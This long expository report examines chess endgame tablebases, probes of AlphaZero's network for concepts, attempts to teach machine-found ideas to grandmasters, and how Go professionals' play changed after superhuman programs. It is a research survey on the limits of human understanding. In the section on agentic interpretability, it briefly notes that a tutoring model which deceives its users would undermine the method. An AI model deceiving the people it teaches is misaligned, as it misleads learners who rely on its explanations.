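The table for two bishops against a knight soon helped the grandmaster Jan Timman win a game. At the Linares tournament in 1992, he and another grandmaster, Jonathan Speelman, adjourned a game in a position that could lead to this ending. (At the time, players could stop a long game and analyse it before resuming.) According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared with published computer analysis and beat Speelman. Both men were among the thirteen people Roycroft had invited to explain the queen and bishops.

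This was one game, and *A Database as a Second* adds that the tables had otherwise hardly affected grandmaster play. Still, Timman used knowledge from a table that Roycroft couldn't fully master. Timman didn't need to master it, because he only had to beat Speelman from one family of positions, and not in the fewest possible moves.

Another of the thirteen, the British grandmaster John Nunn, drew much more general lessons. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, he worked through more than twenty of Thompson's endings. Haworth and Velliste credit the books with correcting older analysis, identifying new patterns and making the theory easier to use in play. By the end of the series, Nunn was confident that people would keep finding explanations of endgames "in more human friendly terms".

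A strategy can be "perfect" in two senses. It may always get the best possible result, or it may also get there by the shortest route. Tablebases do both, but a player mostly cares about the result. Roycroft won eight games out of ten with play that was far from the shortest. The master who doubted that the phases were real made the same point about the queen and bishops when he said that players need an organised procedure they can follow rather than the fastest solution. He thought the most important thing players had learned from the computer was that the queen wins, except against one known defensive position. That lesson can be stated in one sentence, and a player who knows it will try to win where others would agree to a draw.

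### Wins that last for hundreds of moves

The most extreme tablebase wins don't appear to have a short explanation. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a forced mate in 262 moves with a rook and knight against two knights. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé compared seeing the moves to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian," and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

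Krabbé didn't think perfection alone made the moves strange. If chess is a draw with best play, as he assumed, every move that keeps the draw is perfect, so a quiet game between weak club players may consist entirely of perfect moves. But the side with the rook and knight has to make progress towards mate for hundreds of moves against perfect defence.

The record rose to 549 moves with seven pieces, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). In that win, White promotes a pawn to a knight on the sixth move, and the real difficulty starts only then. For this reason the physicist Marc Bourzutschky, who has computed many of these endings, prefers to count moves only until a capture, a promotion or mate. On that count the record went from 243 moves with six pieces to 517 with seven. *Eight-piece tablebases*, a progress report on Chess.com, mentions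 a prediction that it would roughly double again, to about a thousand with eight. But the longest eight-piece win that Bourzutschky had found by 2022 took 584 moves, only 13% more than the seven-piece record.

Nobody could win like this in a tournament, where a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) therefore calls the 584-move win strictly theoretical. Length is also a rough measure of difficulty, since a long win might repeat one simple manoeuvre many times. Krabbé's verdict on the 262-move mate suggests that it does not, but this is one player's impression.

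The eight-piece tables that Lichess released in February 2026 are closer to ordinary chess. They cover positions with at least one white pawn and one black pawn facing each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, so Bourzutschky could compute these endings without first computing all the others. They make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in play. Even so, the tables take up 63 tebibytes. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a forum thread from 2026, the developer of a program that could build a complete eight-piece set doesn't expect to see one before the end of 2030.

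Lichess used the new tables to check some famous games. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, only one bishop move, into the corner of the board, would have saved Black on move 66. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the table confirmed it. In other games, the tables showed exceptions to what players believe. When Peter Leko played Alexander Beliavsky in 2000, they reached a type of position that players normally expect to be a draw because of the colour of Black's bishop, but White could have won.

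### Why a short description may be useless

In one sense, every tablebase has a very short description, because the rules of chess and the instructions for working backwards determine every entry. Van Emden and Vellino put the code for a program that searches the entire game at around 10,000 bytes, which is a few pages of text. No person can play from those pages, because applying them takes far too much calculation. A player needs a description that is short enough to remember and leads quickly to the right move.

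There may not be one, as a little counting suggests. Suppose a table has N positions and each is either a win or a draw. There are 2^N ways to fill in the table, but fewer than 2^k descriptions that are shorter than k bits. The share of tables with a description that short is therefore less than

2^k / 2^N = 2^(k − N)

With 100 positions and a limit of 90 bits, the share is below 2^(−10), so fewer than one in a thousand of all possible tables can be shortened by even a tenth.

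Chess tables aren't filled in at random, so this doesn't prove that any particular ending lacks a usable description. Endings can have a lot of pattern, as the rook's shrinking rectangle shows. But even though a short, slow program can produce the whole table, there may be no short, quick set of rules that does the same.

The size of compressed endgame tables hints at how complicated perfect play can be. ChessBase puts the complete seven-piece set at well over 18 terabytes, more than 14,000 times what Michie and Johnston thought a person could store by the age of 50. This is only an upper limit on the information perfect play requires, and better compression can lower it. An earlier version took up around 140 terabytes before a new format, which also records different information, reduced the size. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) conjectures that such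 savings have a limit. It observes that endings which take more calculation also tend to need more storage, but does not prove that they must.

People can often use a description that is slightly wrong. A few principles may win most positions in an ending, even if the exceptions are too numerous to memorize. Understanding then fails gradually, as it did for Roycroft in the fourth phase of his bishops' win, and a better teacher such as Nunn can help people follow more of the strategy. For the longest wins, if Krabbé is right, even a grandmaster has no useful principles to start from.

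This supports one part of the claim that machines reach what people can't, since people seem able to prove some facts about chess by computer that they can't turn into a strategy they could understand and use. But Thompson's program had no special access to those facts. Berliner and Day could see all four pieces and knew every rule the program used. They lacked the answers to some four million cases and a short rule to replace them. If nobody could explain one of AlphaZero's moves, that alone wouldn't show that AlphaZero had perceived a hidden aspect of chess, because a plain list of answers can be just as baffling. A neural network, however, has to store what it learns in far less space than a table of every chess position would need, so it may contain reusable concepts that a tablebase lacks.

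## Does AlphaZero hold chess concepts that grandmasters lack?

Each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can search these for reusable concepts, which a tablebase lacks. If they found a concept that grandmasters don't have, and grandmasters chose better moves after learning it, that would be stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than any surprising move.

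### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, began with concepts that players already have. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and had a computer score each one for concepts such as whose pieces are worth more or whose king is safer. For each concept they then trained a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies every activation in a layer by a fixed weight and adds the results. A formula this simple can't do much chess reasoning, so if it predicts the concept in positions it wasn't trained on, the network must already have computed most of what is needed to identify that concept.

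The probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero, although it had trained without human games. The probes mostly did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so the concepts came from the training. AlphaZero also learned them in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. It learned the value of the pieces first, and its values ended up close to the usual textbook figures. King safety and mobility began to matter much only after about 32,000 training steps. Before he saw these results, Kramnik compared games between early and later versions of the program and described much the same sequence.

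A probe can show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. Most probes also reached their best accuracy about halfway through the network, so they don't explain what the later layers do. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these layers either choose the move or compute features outside the set of human concepts they tested. They also used an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations without reference to human concepts, and they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

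Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts become harder to detect in the later layers of a different network, the one from DeepMind researchers that plays at grandmaster level without search. In the early layers, their probes recognised concepts such as a knight outpost, a secure forward square for a knight, with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65%, where chance is 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the late layers "think like aliens". That is a strong conclusion to draw from the decline, because a network that has to output a move can drop information it no longer needs.

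Not every difference between AlphaZero and human players reflects an insight. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times from different random starting points and compared how the networks answered the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening where many experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two favoured the alternative almost as strongly. Anyone who had seen only one of these networks could have mistaken a chance result of training for a discovery about the opening.

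### Looking for what only the machine knows

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find new concepts. This report used its 2023 preprint as an example of the *teachable* level. In the paper, M is what the machine knows, H is what humans know, and the target is M − H, the knowledge that the machine has and humans lack.

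The answer depends largely on what Schut and colleagues count as superhuman knowledge. They say that a system may play better than people through computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or knowledge that people don't have, and they count the last two as superhuman knowledge. A concept can therefore belong to M − H (the machine's knowledge minus human knowledge) if it only combines familiar ideas in a new way, even if people are able to grasp it.

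The method starts from the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers in a position. Schut and colleagues compare the preferred line with one that the search rated clearly lower. They assume that AlphaZero had a reason for the choice, and that this reason shows up as a concept that is more strongly present at each step of the preferred line. A concept is a list of weights v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying the weights by the activations z and adding up gives a score, written v · z, for how strongly a position shows the concept. The computer then has to solve this problem:

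minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t steps into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of the rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Making it small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept uses only the necessary activations.

Suppose a layer had three activations, with values (5, 2, 7) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 8) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so the concept would depend on the first activation alone. Weights that are all zero would also satisfy the inequality as written, so the method can only work if the preferred line has to score higher by some margin. The real layers have thousands of activations, and Schut and colleagues compare the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points. The problem is *convex*,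 which means that any answer better than its near neighbours is also the best overall. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

A list of weights means nothing to a chess player. To show what it represents, Schut and colleagues look for *prototypes*, other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line beats a rejected line on the same score. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes a long time and relieves the pressure on Black, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

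### Choosing concepts that are teachable and new

The procedure produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and lists of weights that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues favoured ideas that AlphaZero learned late by using positions where two strong versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

For the teachability filter, they needed a student that could play chess but didn't know the concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, the latest one that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained this student to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved much more, and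 50 passes through a small set improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To filter concepts for novelty, Schut and colleagues had to decide what counts as human knowledge. They fed 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's games into AlphaZero's network, then compared the *rank* of the resulting activations. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation were always twice another, the pair would add only one to the rank. In layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, so at least 412 directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games can't be built by combining those from the human games. The input had almost the same rank for both, 730 for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's, so a greater variety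 of raw positions doesn't explain the difference.

Extra directions are not necessarily extra concepts, however, and they may not be useful. AlphaZero's network trained entirely on its own games, so the extra directions may only reflect finer distinctions among the kinds of positions it has seen most often. The comparison also bases H on the games grandmasters have played, which may omit ideas they know but avoid because they are too risky when time is limited.

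The filter itself measures how well a concept's weights can be rebuilt from the main directions of each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passes if this number is positive no matter how many directions Schut and colleagues allow. So "novel" means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do, even if human games describe it fairly well. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. About 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

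### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom has held a world championship title. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players got the same concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but with no explanation in words and no hint of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

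| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than the 7 of 15 they list. All four players improved either way, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

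One of the puzzles shows what they had to find. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward. Black pushes a pawn one square to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that the black pawn has moved.

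That pawn stands on the side of the board where Black's king is about to take shelter. Three moves later, White can capture a knight, let Black's bishop take the queen, and then capture that bishop. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6. White has no quick checkmate and continues developing pieces. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square, but with the pawn on its new square, Black's king is exposed and White stands better.

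Both ideas here are familiar. Players often provoke an opponent into weakening the pawns near the king, and they know that a queen is sometimes worth giving up. The combination is surprising, especially the sacrifice of a queen for a slow, long-term gain. But the grandmaster's mistake doesn't prove that a concept was missing, because a player who knew both ideas but didn't calculate as far as the sacrifice would also have put the bishop on the sensible square.

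The improvement afterwards is better evidence. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four new ones after it, so something carried over, though it is hard to say what. Schut and colleagues describe the common theme as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses in order to place one's pieces better, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples share. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called an idea in this puzzle "not natural" but explained its purpose clearly.

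### How much the improvement proves

Each stage had 12 to 16 puzzles, so luck matters a good deal. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two stages at random, which prevents deliberate bias but doesn't guarantee that the later puzzles were as hard as the earlier ones. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If teaching had no effect and improvements were as likely as declines, at least eight improvements among ten changes would happen about 5.5% of the time.

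Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The net gain was eleven puzzles, from eight rises, three ties and two falls. Whatever the sizes of those rises and falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. That puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than about seven, which would all but rule out luck. The result still suggests learning, but much less firmly than the published figure implies. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

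A more serious problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. Someone who has just seen a dozen strange but strong moves may start looking for strange moves, and so match AlphaZero more often without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that elite players already search for unusual ideas, so a reminder should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is plausible, but these players missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, so they had plenty of room to improve just by looking for unusual moves.

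The experiment with the student networks did include such a comparison, and the students learned more from the concept's prototypes than from random positions. But training on the prototypes also made them better at random positions. The prototypes may simply be unusually instructive, in which case some of the grandmasters' gain could also be a general improvement in their chess.

Using AlphaZero's move as the answer key may also have marked some good moves wrong. AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster, so its move is usually a good standard, but a position can have two equally good moves, as in the Ruy Lopez. Schut and colleagues excluded pairs of lines that AlphaZero's search rated about the same, which helps but doesn't establish that every move the grandmasters chose instead was worse. The puzzles are public, so outsiders can examine them. But the grandmasters' individual answers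 are private, and outsiders can't repeat the search for concepts on AlphaZero because its code and games are proprietary.

Even if we accept the result, it applies only to concepts that passed the teachability filter. Many of the rejected candidates were probably noise or ideas that the student already had. Others may have been real knowledge that the student failed to learn from a few examples. Because the student was another neural network, its failures are weak evidence about what a person could learn. The study provides good, if modest, evidence that AlphaZero had some ideas that world-class players had overlooked and could learn. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is like that, because it excluded nearly everything that was hard to teach.

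Grandmasters may have missed the learnable concepts more out of habit than because AlphaZero has any special perception. Schut and colleagues speculate that people form fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, whereas AlphaZero gives less weight to piece count and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The Go players' rule about shoulder hits was a similar expectation.

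### Putting machine concepts into words

The grandmasters, who are among the best chess players alive, learned from examples alone. Most people would need an explanation to learn from a machine. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will have to coin new words for machine concepts. If researchers label a pattern in a network "sentiment", readers will assume that it matches the human idea. With a new word, they would know that it may not. New words also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat".

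Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description in existing words may exist for any machine concept, but they think it would often be too cumbersome to use. This concession considerably weakens the case that machine concepts are beyond the human mind. If people can describe a concept in a few pages, they can probably learn it, and the lack of a word for it is only an inconvenience. They would struggle if the shortest usable description were as long as a tablebase.

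The same three researchers and a new colleague, Oyvind Tafjord, later tested the idea more fully on language models. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes how they added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a request produced the intended kind of answer, such as a single sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the request with the model's description. If the description was accurate, the model should behave the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way to the target on average, and the model's own longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way.

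Some descriptions worked for the model but made little sense to people. Google's small model Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave much shorter replies when asked for "a lack answer", although it had never learned the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. They show that an explanation can pass a test on machines and still tell a person nothing. People also chose most of the concepts, such as flattery or brevity, so the experiments mainly tested whether a model can learn a word for a human idea.

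Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose teaching by conversation. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model tracks what the learner knows and explains itself without waiting to be asked. Their example is an imaginary chess tutor built on a language model version of AlphaZero. It would notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, introduce a concept with the made-up name "super_chess_37", and design puzzles that lead up to it. Unlike the four grandmasters, the player could ask questions. Kim and colleagues warn that the method relies on a cooperative model and may not suit one that deceives its users. It is also hard to evaluate, because every learner's replies change the lesson.

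Today's language models would need help to be such a tutor. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight of them to explain why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to be a *motif*, a property that a short program can check, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". A good motif should be true of positions that follow from the better move and false of positions that follow from the worse one. It should also be false of *nearby negatives*, positions reached when the player starts with the better move but later throws away the advantage. These closely resemble the good positions, so they expose motifs that describe the board without explaining why the move is better. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three kinds of position, with eight unseen positions of each kind.

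The eight models did badly. The best scored 17.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%. One of Fable 5's motifs checked only that the two queens stood on particular squares. It matched the examples given to the model but also matched every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

Press and Golubev then gave the models a method called *BinProp*. A model proposes a motif, and a computer checks how often it occurs in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. A material advantage, for instance, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The computer keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions and rejects most of those that largely duplicate a better one. After 100 rounds, the method selects the motifs that best fit the move in question. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%. All eight models also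 improved at Go.

Even 29.6% is below the average of about 35% that tossing a coin for every position would give on this measure. The models' motifs can do worse than a coin toss because positions of the same kind look alike, so a motif tends to get a whole group right or wrong. The scores do seem to measure something useful, since sets of motifs with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two lines was better. Fifteen titled players preferred the BinProp explanation in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval, from 48.5 to 70.9%, includes 50%, so they may have had no overall preference.

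Most of the motifs the models found would be familiar to a club player, including extra material, having both bishops, dangerous advanced pawns and an enemy piece with no good squares to move to. Experts can recognise the advantage that a move leads to even if none of them would have found the move. Press and Golubev don't test whether their motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning, but an explanation can be useful to a player even if the engine arrived at the move in some other way.

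## Have human players learned what the machines know?

The four grandmasters each worked on a couple of dozen puzzles. Professional Go players have had superhuman programs to study with since 2017, and records of their games go back much further. Researchers can therefore check whether a whole profession has improved, and in what way.

### Better moves since 2017

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's choice, counting a smaller gap as a better decision. Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

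*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compares professional games from before and after February 2017, when an update to Leela gave the public its first Go program stronger than the best professionals. Before the update, each move professionals made in the first 30 moves of a game lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 30%. Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a game, so the improvement must have come from the players themselves.

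Both studies grade moves with the kind of program that players train with, so a move will score well merely for matching the moves the program would choose. Game results don't have this problem. Players under 27 improved more than older players, and their chance of winning a game also rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to the older group after the release.

The pattern of gains suggests that the programs caused them, though other things could have changed in 2017. Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had shown less interest in AI. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far below professional strength.

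Chess players, by contrast, did gain from weak machines. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from the time of the first chess computers. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Western shops began selling these computers in the late 1970s, while a microchip shortage kept them out of the Soviet Union. This let the researchers compare players with and without access. Access improved people's play because a computer could replace a scarce training partner. But its owners didn't learn to exploit typically human mistakes, which the computer did not make.

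So people can improve by training with a machine even if it has nothing new to teach them. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains in Go, because players could also practice with the Go program Crazy Stone.

### Newer moves, but less variety

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their data. This novel move had been coming later as the record of past games grew, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

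Novel moves also became better. They scored 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index before the strong programs arrived, and only 0.09 points worse afterwards. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved human play partly by encouraging players to try new moves. But the direct effect must be small, because each game has only one novel move among the 60 or so that the researchers analysed. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so novel moves account for only about 3% of the average improvement, unless playing a novel move early also leads to positions that people play better.

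Players' openings became more alike at the same time. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined corner patterns in more than 52,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. Professionals had almost never played the pattern that became most popular after 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the top four patterns had stayed between 8 and 13% for about 15 years, then jumped to as much as 37%.

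Choi and colleagues also measured variety with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of all the patterns' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If n patterns are equally common, the index H is 1/n. H rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

Play can become more novel and less varied at the same time if everyone abandons the old patterns for the same few new ones. Shin and colleagues compared each game with earlier games, whereas Choi and colleagues compared games within a single year with one another.

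Factors other than AI also change how varied openings are. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) traces four centuries of professional play using more than 118,000 games. According to a newsletter summary, The Fight to Spread Life's *Four Centuries of Go*, Beheim found that variety peaked in Japan's imperial era and declined as Go became popular around the world. However, a slow decline can't explain the sudden jump after 2017.

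The strongest professionals converged the most. By 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because programs don't explain their moves, so only the best players can work out why a new pattern is good and how to continue from it. But top players could also just be more diligent at memorising. In the 2023 study the weakest professionals improved their moves slightly more than the strongest, by up to 49% against 45%, so players who adopt more of the new patterns evidently don't always gain more from them.

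### Imitation or understanding?

A player who has only memorised a program's moves should improve only where those moves apply. One who understands them should also do better in positions nobody has prepared, and be able to give reasons that help in new cases.

Shin and colleagues tested the first of these in several ways. They began by removing every move that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves, about 60% of the total, had also improved. This is fairly weak evidence against memorisation, because a player might have memorised another program's first choice or KataGo's second.

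By move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game, yet the quality of play also rose between moves 21 and 50, so players were not reciting whole games. But Go players often memorise local sequences, and they can play a memorised corner sequence even when the board as a whole is new.

The best test examines players' replies immediately after an opponent departs from the program's preferred moves. Memorised lines are of little use at that point, yet these replies improved too. This makes it unlikely that memory explains all of the improvement, though it may explain some, since players can prepare answers to common deviations.

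The size of the gains at different stages is less encouraging. In the 2023 study, younger players' extra improvement over older ones was 0.203 percentage points per move in the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 when averaged over the first 180. The longer stretch includes the opening, so the average for the later moves alone is roughly

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02

That is about a tenth of the advantage in the opening, though the figure is rough because some games end before move 180. Choi and colleagues argue that people gain most in the opening because it has the most possibilities and is the hardest stage to judge, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. Players also began to spend less time on the first 30 moves and more on moves 60 to 120, as one would expect if they had prepared the opening at home.

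Besides recommending moves, programs show the winning chances for several candidate moves and the likely continuations, so a player can try a different reply and see what goes wrong. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that people improve by observing this reasoning process. The timing is consistent with this. From March 2016, anyone could study the moves AlphaGo had played against Lee Sedol, but Choi and colleagues saw improvement begin only after people could try out moves on a program themselves.

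People don't always learn from the right answer when it is available. Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 players on an online chess platform in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*. Feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse, yet players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

It is harder to measure whether professionals can explain what they have learned. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, has said that players used to replay games together and discuss which moves were mistakes. He now finds this almost meaningless, because AI programs show exactly how much each move hurts a player's position. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor whom Graham quotes in the forum post *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, says that top players have not yet worked out the general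 principles behind AI moves. The KataGo developer likewise thinks such judgement comes mainly from practice. This judgement seems to help in some new positions, but professionals have no theory that they could teach.

The share of Shin Jin-seo's moves that match an AI's is weak evidence of imitation, though people cite it as a sign of that. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that he matches the AI's choice over 37% of the time. But about 40% of professional moves in Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, also matched KataGo's, and professionals who had never seen a strong program often chose the same moves as one. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, so they don't show that Shin Jin-seo matches programs less often than his predecessors did.

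### More entangled games

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined whether fights in different parts of the board have come to depend more on one another. If players had learned only new corner patterns, the rest of the game might look much the same as before.

They treat a position as a network whose nodes are groups of connected stones and areas that neither side yet controls. To measure how strongly two nodes are linked, they add a stone at a random empty point, have KataGo predict again who will own each part of the board, and repeat this with other random points. The link is strong if the predictions for the two nodes tend to shift together, or consistently in opposite directions. Its strength also depends on the distance between the nodes, the size of the contested areas and how close each group is to capture.

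Their measure of *strategic tension* is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. Suppose there are four groups of stones and every link has strength w. If the groups form two separate pairs, λ₁ equals w. If each group is linked to all the others, λ₁ equals 3w. So λ₁ is high when one move can affect many fights at once.

Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026. The total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its old level. Professionals now play with slightly less tension than the program Leela Zero.

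Tension falls as amateurs improve. Beginners' games have even more of it than random play, because beginners get into many cramped local fights. The rise in tension among professionals is therefore unlikely to come from ordinary improvement. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals have adopted a style closer to that of the programs.

But the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were far weaker than professionals, and the later version that Choi and colleagues tested did not improve the quality of professional moves. Professionals may already have been starting to play more complicated games for their own reasons, and AlphaGo may have sped this up.

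Professional Go players still make more errors than programs do later in the game. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points of territory by KataGo's estimate, and looked only at positions in which both sides still had a real chance of winning. Since 2016, professionals have made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rises to between 5 and 10% in moves 80 to 150 and approaches 15% around moves 170 to 190. A mixed group of tournament programs averaged about 2%, with a fairly steady rate throughout the game.

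Fatigue and time pressure may explain part of the human increase, and KataGo may underestimate the errors of programs that resemble it. Even so, the paper's title goes further than its evidence. Professionals enter more complicated positions than they used to, but the error rates cover only games since 2016, so they can't show whether today's players play equally complicated positions better than their predecessors did.

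A small head start can make up for the gap between the best human Go player and a machine. Lantz describes a match in which Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two.

### How a machine's discovery survives

Go professionals can consult a program again whenever they forget something. Two laboratory experiments tested what happens when people have to pass on a machine's discovery without that help.

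In the first, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people planned routes through small networks in which each step gained or lost points. Each person watched the previous player's route, then had 15 seconds to enter their own route of eight steps. The researchers built 1,600 chains of eight players, and in half of them the second player was an algorithm. People tend to dismiss any route that starts with a large loss, even if it leads to larger gains. The algorithm had the opposite tendency, although the researchers had tuned it to perform about as well as a person overall.

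In networks where the human habit lowered scores, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the chain would have produced without it. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which could be chance, and later people had none. The discovery died out because people kept correcting the steps that looked wrong. When two routes scored equally well, people copied about 17% fewer steps from the algorithm's, and they also copied less from human routes that included large losses. A dislike of machines can't be the reason, because nobody knew whether they were watching a person or an algorithm.

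The second experiment gave the machine's strategy a better chance of being passed on. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people took part in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the task by trial and error. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, copied each solution and then tried the network themselves.

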